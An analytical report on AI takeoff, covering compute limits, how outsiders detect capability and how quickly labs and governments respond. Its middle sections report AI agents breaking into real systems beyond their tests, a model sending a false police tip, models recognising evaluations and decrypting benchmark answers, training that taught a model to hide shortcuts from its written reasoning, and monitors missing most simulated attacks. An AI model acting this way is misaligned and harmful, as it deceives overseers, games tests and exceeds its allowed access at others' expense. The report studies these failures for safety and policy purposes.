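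Spending on coding agents is more direct evidence of dependence on computing power. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The economists' formula treats thinking and computing power as separate inputs, but AI thinking also uses computing power. A company under a supply cutoff would have to divide its installed chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. If it gave half to each, doubling the number of AI researchers without more efficient software would leave no chips for experiments. Forethought's interviewees didn't face this choice, because the scenario gave the AI workers their own machines.

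### Why fast progress in algorithms is weak evidence

A writer at Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, and puts an 80% chance on a figure between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate of threefold a year. The published estimates have margins of error that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because companies rarely disclose training compute and tests of ability soon become too easy to be useful.

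Even the guess of a tenfold efficiency gain a year is puzzling. It implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI considers two explanations, and each implies that some of the measured gain depended on chips.

The first is better training data. Developers now filter their data carefully and use existing models to write more of it. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute and leave out what was used to train the large one. A project with a fixed number of chips could still use this method with the large models it already has, but it would save much less compute if it first had to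 train a better model to imitate.

The second explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues' appendix, is that some algorithms help only at large scale. One study compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that advantage comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

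Measured efficiency could therefore have kept rising for years as training runs grew, even if researchers had found nothing new after those two changes. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the study's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the estimate extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. The effect also can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Better data is probably an easier explanation for that improvement.

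Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the problem but thinks it is small in practice. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the company reports a roughly 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a scaled-down version of the 2026 model with 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this version, the real gain on fixed hardware is 2.5-fold.

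As a growth rate, 2.5-fold is about a quarter less than 3.3-fold, so an r of 1.2 would fall below 1, to about 0.9. Davidson expects the true correction to be smaller, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and training runs grow less in that time. He may be right, but even a modest correction matters when r is so close to 1. No company has published the comparison.

This test would still leave out the compute used in the search. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate as the length of the tasks its models could complete. In their model, where new algorithms come only from experiments, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of task length, and if compute stopped growing, progress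 would slow toward zero. When the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of task length by about 45%.

The paper states that its model rules out software-only growth by assumption, so the model is not evidence that such growth is impossible. The paper also tests one of the model's predictions on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models whose members differ mainly in training compute. Task length rose with compute roughly as predicted, but other theories predict the same pattern. The historical record doesn't show whether extra chips produced the new algorithms or researchers would have found most of them anyway. Developers had more chips almost every year, so the record contains no period that resembles a cutoff in chip supply.

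### Experiments that could separate chips from ideas

Companies could create such a period on purpose. Epoch AI suggests testing how a shortage of compute affects software progress, and repeating the comparisons between old and new algorithms at larger scales. A company might take comparable research teams, randomly assign each a large or small compute budget, and ask all of them to make a model of fixed size cheaper to train. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most chips to the projects they already consider promising.

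To estimate σ, the company would also have to vary the amount of thinking. It could give some teams in each group ten times as many AI agents as the others, counting the chips that run the agents separately from the teams' budgets. If the extra agents helped teams with small budgets about as much as teams with large ones, a shortage of chips would not be limiting what the extra thinking could achieve. If they helped only the teams that could run many experiments, σ would be low. Agents suit this kind of experiment better than people do because every team can use copies of the same agent.

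The company would then have to train larger models with the winning algorithms, because an idea that works in a small test may fail in a big one. Small tests can also miss good ideas. Forethought's interviewees noted that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team with few chips could have discarded it. Only a handful of companies can afford tests near the size of their best models, and even they could not reproduce a workforce hundreds of times larger than today's. An experiment lasting a few months might also miss methods that researchers would develop if they had few chips for years.

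Publishing existing records would cost much less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee that work. With several years of these figures from several companies, researchers could replace the one-third ratio assumed in Whitfill and Wu's data and check whether the number of large experiments has stayed constant.

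## Observations of capability that outsiders did not see

Until companies publish records like these, suppliers and governments have to judge an AI system by what its developer tells them and what they can observe. A utility could cut off a data center in minutes, but it won't do that to a paying customer without a reason. In the condition *w* + *a* + *b* < *T*, outsiders have no such reason until the end of *w*, and nobody starts negotiating a response before then.

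Capability can be hidden in three ways. A developer may have a model it hasn't released. A model may be able to do things it doesn't do in tests, so its developer may not know about them either. Or a model may already have done something that nobody noticed. A law that made developers tell governments everything they know would reveal the unreleased models, but not anything the developers had missed.

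### Models that only their developers have used

On October 16, 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic found a faster way to solve 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each about three on-off switches, and the task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets them all. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ possible settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying every one. Two computer scientists conjectured in 1999 that the running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. The new algorithm refutes this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than *n*. The proof-checking software Lean has verified the refutation. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with no human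 input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output.

The public learned of the result ten days later. An OpenAI model had found a similar algorithm on the same day as Anthropic's, and both companies announced their results on October 26, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. So the delay mostly reflects how long it takes to write up a theorem that a company wants people to read, and is weak evidence of how long a company could keep quiet about something more valuable as a secret, such as a cheaper way to train models.

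The ten days also count only from when the model found the algorithm. It may have had the ability for weeks or months before that, because somebody first has to give a model the right problem and enough time. In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that was then unproved. The model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Anthropic reports that the model then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound, a lesser result than a proof. If Sumner had stopped after the first attempt, Anthropic might have concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of work. The result was public by August 17, when Channel Insider published *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*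 (2026).

Two companies solved 3-SAT on the same day, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that neither was far ahead of the other in mathematics. A decisive advantage requires a lead over everyone, including rivals with unreleased models. But one coincidence in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where companies publish less. Government access to models before release would only partly help, because a company can use a model in its own research well before the planned release.

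### Abilities and habits that tests miss

Developers test models for dangerous behavior before releasing them, and some models recognize the tests. Anthropic used to run three families of scenarios that gave a model the chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It chose not to publish the full results in the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), the report released with that model. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic explains that the model, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, had often written that it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized the tests at times when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

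Some evidence suggests that the distrust was sensible. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test, and Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested. This doesn't prove that recognizing a test caused the better behavior, because Claude itself decided which scenarios were tests. Whatever made some scenarios look artificial might also have given it less reason to misbehave in them.

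Recognizing a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model identified the test, which measures how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. The sudden-takeover view instead requires a model to hide a dangerous skill by deliberately performing badly. Neither the Haiku nor the BrowseComp results show this. Christiano doubts it would happen because developers keep training their models to do as well as they can, and that reason still applies.

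Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, the working notes it produces before it answers or acts. Training can make those notes less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and unintentionally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was mostly going away.

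The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, and it learned to mention fewer, though nobody had tried to train it to be secretive. Google cites this unintended result as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. Google could still count the unmentioned shortcuts, so it must have had another way to detect them. Unlike a shortcut, a plan that a model hasn't acted on yet leaves no traces in the finished work.

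Anthropic misread a model's reasoning even though it had complete records. In July 2026 it reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it blamed this largely on operational failures. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the three models wrote that the systems they reached were simulated, though one later realized its mistake and stopped. The third, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When its researchers replayed the most serious case and made it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

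Anthropic had no warning of this from its pre-release tests because it had never run an exercise that had no solution within the rules and also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Testers find a behavior far more easily when they create the conditions that bring it out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing the behavior at least once in ten runs. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, a rate at which a tester would need about 54,000 runs for the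 same chance. The two sets of runs used different exercises and models, so the rates don't show that one model is thousands of times worse than another.

### Actions that nobody noticed

The July review happened only because of an accident at OpenAI, whose model had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test. Willison (2026) recounts that this prompted Anthropic to check its own logs, where it found three incidents, the earliest from April. The search missed a batch of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

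In between, Anthropic published a report on the danger of sabotage by its latest models, including Opus 4.6. It judged the risk from the models' own actions to be low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). That judgment may well have been right, but Anthropic made it in February without knowing what an early version of the model had done the month before.

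Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- reaching data that was behind a fee or an access token;
- getting around limits on the model's own web tool.

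Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins.

The best-documented case is a false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police on July 18. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police page about an unsolved homicide. It used the page's form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but didn't mention forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). (Anthropic's own report gives October 8.) The police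 called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police already had the tip in their website's records, labeled as spam, but found it only after Anthropic told them about it. They could not have known from an anonymous tip that an AI had written it.

A company may also know about an incident and not tell anyone. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

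| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT algorithm | October 16 | October 16, or soon after | October 26 | 10 days |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | 83 days |
| Gemini logins | May | not public | September | about 4 months |
| Break-in by early Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 | 7 to 8 months |

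In a fast takeoff, delays like the longer ones would leave outsiders little time to respond. If Christiano is right that AI would go from doing only research to controlling robots everywhere in under a year, an eight-month delay in learning of the danger would leave them less than four months to agree on a response, carry it out and wait for it to take effect.

### What outsiders can see from the hardware

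A large data center would be far harder for outsiders to miss. At about 1,000 watts per chip, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. The owner needs land, permits, a construction crew, a grid connection or turbines, and chips from one of a few suppliers. If MIRI's treaty notes are right, intelligence agencies could probably find even a data center a tenth as large.

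Outsiders also get much of this evidence early. A developer has to order new gas turbines years in advance, so the manufacturer learns early how much power the developer plans to use. If an AI project can become dangerous only after building something very large, outsiders could know about the construction before the danger begins, and *w* could be close to zero. New robot factories would be even easier to notice because of their deliveries of metal and parts, although in Shulman's account people see the factories and approve of them.

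Outsiders can learn how big a project is by counting its machines, but they learn much less about what its AI can do. For example, a model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce the 14 million tokens behind the 3-SAT result in about 39 hours. Even if it had a hundred chips to itself, it would have drawn about 100 kilowatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the power capacity of the world's AI data centers. Nobody watching an electricity meter could have known that the machines were disproving a 27-year-old conjecture instead of doing routine work.

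The same problem grows when software improves quickly. Suppose an outsider knows exactly how many chips a developer has, but last had good information about its software two years ago. MIRI's researchers and Epoch AI's writer suggest yearly efficiency gains of threefold and tenfold. At those rates, the software would now be nine or a hundred times as efficient, so the outsider would still be unsure by a factor of about 11 how much AI work the chips could do. Outsiders also tend to overestimate the compute used in training, which makes a developer's software look less efficient than it is.

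Knowing how many chips a company has also doesn't tell outsiders what it uses them for. A company could move half its machines from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, with no new deliveries and little change in its power use. Customers might notice slower answers or tighter usage limits, but an ordinary chip shortage would have the same effects.

Outsiders can learn the most about AI capability from hardware if progress requires new data centers and factories, as it does in Cotra's slow takeoff. Under software-only growth, the machines that outsiders can see stay the same while the AI running on them becomes more capable.

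### Why a missed tip is not a hidden takeover

It would be a mistake to conclude from an unnoticed spam message that an AI could hide a decisive advantage. People overlooked the police tip partly because it had no effect. Taking control of a country would affect many people, who would have good reason to find out what was going on. (An AI that waited until it could win before doing anything visible would avoid this problem, but none of the cases above involved such a plan.)

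Anthropic says that in the four break-ins Claude never tried to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. The records were in Anthropic's own files, unnoticed until somebody searched them. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that OpenAI's agents did work together when they broke into websites, some of them run by the Australian government, but that they were looking for information to complete their tasks. These cases are not evidence that a model can hide from people who are looking for it. But one incident stayed unknown for seven months without any attempt to hide it, and a model that did try might go undetected for longer.

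Larger plans are harder to hide. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs. If reviewers had read 100,000 of those transcripts at random, they would have had about a one in 700 chance of reading any of the seven. If a plan to seize power had taken up 10,000 of the transcripts, they would have had a seven in eight chance of reading at least one.

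They would also have to understand what they were reading. Anthropic found that its new monitors for models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior. The arithmetic works only while the AI runs on machines whose logs people can trust, so it fails if a copy is running elsewhere or if the AI controls the logging software.

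Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's voluntary disclosure was encouraging but showed the need for credible third-party checks. The January break-in supports his point, since Anthropic found it only while gathering transcripts for METR.

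## How quickly governments and companies have acted on AI

Once outsiders learn of a danger, they still have to agree on a response. The time this takes is *a* in the condition *w* + *a* + *b* < *T*, and most of the direct evidence about it comes from 2026. Governments and AI companies made some decisions within days and others over many years, but none of the fast decisions cut off a developer's chips or power.

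### Decisions made in days or weeks

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organizations. Three days later the US Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

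It was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict one of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Three days probably understates how long officials needed, because they had been working on the problem since April, when Anthropic announced how good an earlier Mythos model was at finding security flaws. They also relied on existing export law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized them for using a law that wasn't designed to regulate AI models, and for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds. But writing a new law and agreeing on thresholds would have taken far longer than three days.

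The evidence behind the order was disputed from the start. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, so a Fable without working safeguards could be a threat to national security. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard it is to restrict one model while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That difficulty partly explains the reversal, but the government also got concessions from Anthropic, which built a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and promised officials more early access to its models.

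The order also seems to have influenced OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that officials had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration finished a written framework in August but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

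OpenAI also paused part of its training that summer, its first such pause for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused for two weeks because its models had broken into Hugging Face and because it had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's written policy required it to pause development at that level.

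The pause was narrow. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that it covered reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after two sets of incidents it had reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies competing to look careful without slowing so much that they lose customers.

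On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, this time not prompted by an incident. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In June, Anthropic had indicated that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up.

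### What six weeks of delay is worth

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the figure is slightly higher.

In the group's model, better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. To represent Anthropic's decision, the forecasters delayed one pretraining run by six weeks and let the rest of the company's research continue. During those weeks, staff can still use their existing models to help look for better algorithms, then apply what they find when the run begins. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them.

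A simple calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. If the new model would make research 6% faster, a developer that goes without it for 42 days loses 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If it would make research 50% faster, the developer loses three weeks. A delay like Anthropic's therefore sets a developer back further as AI takes over more of the research.

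Amodei also wants the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran a model from Lifland's group in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months.

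The wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every new AI model, and each delayed model delays the next. The effect is still smaller than one might expect, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock's result doesn't independently support Lifland's, because both depend on the same model of how AI speeds up research.

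Delaying one company also does less than a rule that delays every company, because its rivals keep working. If Anthropic leads and its closest rival is a month behind, stopping Anthropic for six weeks, or even a year, postpones the next advance by a month at most.

A supply cutoff for everyone would not delay the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed. After six weeks, a developer growing fourfold a year would still have about 85% of the computing power it had planned on. But the shortfall would grow every month, so the two-to-three-day estimate does not apply to a long cutoff.

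Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose changing how companies use the chips they already have instead. Companies would tell an auditor how they use their chips, then move most of those used for capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work. In one of their examples, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research. A 15% cap would immediately cut that by about three quarters, without any change to the supply chain. They roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect that delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

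Anthropic mainly wanted its six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft, and none of these figures measures that. If the delay prevents a theft, it could be worth far more than three days.

### Chip controls and international agreements

US controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing so far to a supply cutoff. The US imposed them because of military and economic rivalry, not because an AI system had become dangerous. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of chips that were very fast and also had very fast links to other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of a banned chip with slower links. The department didn't bar sales of such versions until October 2023.

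Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with less processing power. The US government restricted it in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited exports to most of the world, but the new administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, lists several forms the promised replacement could take, from stricter licensing worldwide to controls aimed at places where smuggling is common.

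Even while the rules were in force, smugglers may have brought in about a third of China's computing power. Amodei judges that, after four years of partial controls, the leading US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This doesn't show that the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them. Amodei is still asking for three more bills, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

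The chip controls were easy to announce but hard to maintain. An AI project that needs two more years to become dangerous would have time to find smugglers, buy chips designed to get around the rules, or wait for a president who favors allowing the sales. A project that needs only three months would not have time for this, but a chip cutoff has little effect over so short a period.

Governments have acted even more slowly when many of them had to agree. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, countries at a UN conference in Geneva decided to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Their experts have two more years to write a text, and The Science Diplomat reports that the countries have not settled whether it will be binding. The same month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents.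 It sets no deadlines, and The Next Web notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

These talks are a poor guide to how long a cutoff would take. The negotiators in Geneva faced no emergency that forced them to hurry, and they needed agreement from far more governments than a chip cutoff would. A few countries control the tools, factories and designs behind advanced chips, and the United States could order many of the data centers on its territory to shut down without other governments' agreement. The UN record is more relevant to proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty, which needs wide agreement before an emergency.

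Governments can also ask companies to pause their work voluntarily. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after the companies told officials about weaknesses that their models had found. The government learned of this danger early because the companies volunteered the information. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies described restricted access to the findings and new safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

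| Decision | Trigger | Time to decide | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | reported way around the safeguards | 3 days after release | lifted after 18 days |
| OpenAI's training pause | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's risk rating | weeks | mostly over in 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's training pause | incidents reported in July | weeks | over in several weeks |
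| Anthropic's pretraining delay | no incident | not applicable | planned to last until January |
| Closing the A800 gap in chip controls | Nvidia's redesigned chip | about 11 months | government later allowed stronger chips |
| UN work on autonomous weapons | concern about future weapons | 13 years to start drafting | no rules yet |

### What people can switch off now

Every fast decision in this table relied on a developer that did what it had promised or what officials told it to do. Without that cooperation, outsiders would have few tools to stop an AI system.

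AI companies have the most developed shutdown systems. OpenAI's monitoring now alerts staff when an AI agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the agent's work stops unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI told Axios that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgment knowing what had happened. Anthropic built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

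These systems can stop only what they detect. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times. A single pass would therefore catch, on average, between 23% and 47% of the attacks. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, and ordinary misbehavior may be easier to spot. But an AI trying to seize power would presumably choose the plan it thought least likely to be detected.

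Salesforce's MuleSoft sells customers a more limited control, an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work. This could stop an agent from using a company's accounts, but it would not turn off the model behind the agent, which runs on the developer's machines.

The law so far gives humans little extra leverage over AI. No law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems, according to a supporter of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The bill, announced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to keep that ability. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and the order would stay in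 force while the company appealed. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. That is $7.3 billion a year, less than 1% of the trillion-dollar valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hoped for when they prepared to sell shares.

The bill defines a serious incident broadly enough to include an AI hiding an ability from its monitors, but it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the government had no power to act on it. The government could have answered that a test that reaches another company's servers is no longer the controlled exercise that the exclusion was written for. Developers would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, so the deadline would not have started running during the seven months in which Anthropic did not know about the break-in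 by an early Opus 4.6.

A stronger mechanism would be built into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid license. A government could then shut down installed compute without a developer's help, provided it knew which licenses to withdraw. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The mechanism also wouldn't cover chips already installed without it. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would still make up about 15% of the total after two years. Fifteen percent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 equals 3 million H100s, far more than a dangerous project would need.

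### Whether clear danger speeds decisions

Optimists can point out that people acted quickly once they knew of a specific danger. The Opus 4.6 break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, but both companies paused within weeks of their discoveries that summer. If that pattern holds, better monitoring would help more than faster political decisions.

But these were easy decisions compared with shutting down a leading developer. One company or one department could make each of them alone. They set work back by days or weeks, and whoever made them could reverse them. Cutting the power to a large developer would hurt its customers and investors immediately, and officials could not promise that it would end soon. The record is therefore good evidence of the shortest that *a* can be, but it is a poor guide to how long *a* would be for a decision that stopped a project.

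Dependence on AI is one reason to expect a longer delay. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when Commerce acted against it, and they could go back to older models. Officials may also need the AI themselves. The Center for AI Safety notes a June Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, so an agency the government would consult about shutting down such a model might be one of its users.

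The evidence on rivalry is more mixed. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, arguing that keeping it while others raced on would not make the world safer. That supports the pessimists, but Anthropic later delayed a model on its own, and OpenAI kept its written commitment to pause when Astra reached the "Critical" level. Rivalry has not prevented short delays, though it is less clear whether it would prevent long ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

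Committing in advance seems to be the best way to shorten *a*, since people can argue about the threshold before anyone has to act on it. But companies can rewrite their commitments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify.

Disputed warnings could cause the longest delays. The June order went through quickly because Commerce did not have to convince anyone first, but Congress would need convincing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why law lags so far behind AI by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months, but advises lobbying Washington for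 one only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Until then, Jurkovic would rather put the effort into AI companies and the state of California.

Past delays also affect which kind of leverage could work. If outsiders took seven months to notice a project that was a year from a decisive advantage, then agreed on a response within a month, about as fast as the companies acted in 2026, a supply cutoff would probably come too late. Four months after the cutoff, a developer whose computing power had been growing fourfold a year would still have 63% of the computing power it had planned to have by then. Switching off the machines could still work, but nobody has yet decided to do that to a leading developer.

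## Where direct debates and expert forecasts locate the disagreement

People on the two sides have occasionally debated each other directly, and the records show which assumptions each person kept and which they were willing to drop. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about what the world would look like just before AI became dangerous. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and an online commenter argued about whether an AI could survive the end of human industry. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how long AI will need people.

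### Whether anyone would notice the step before

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then discussed it in a chat. Christiano held that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5% a year to continue until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

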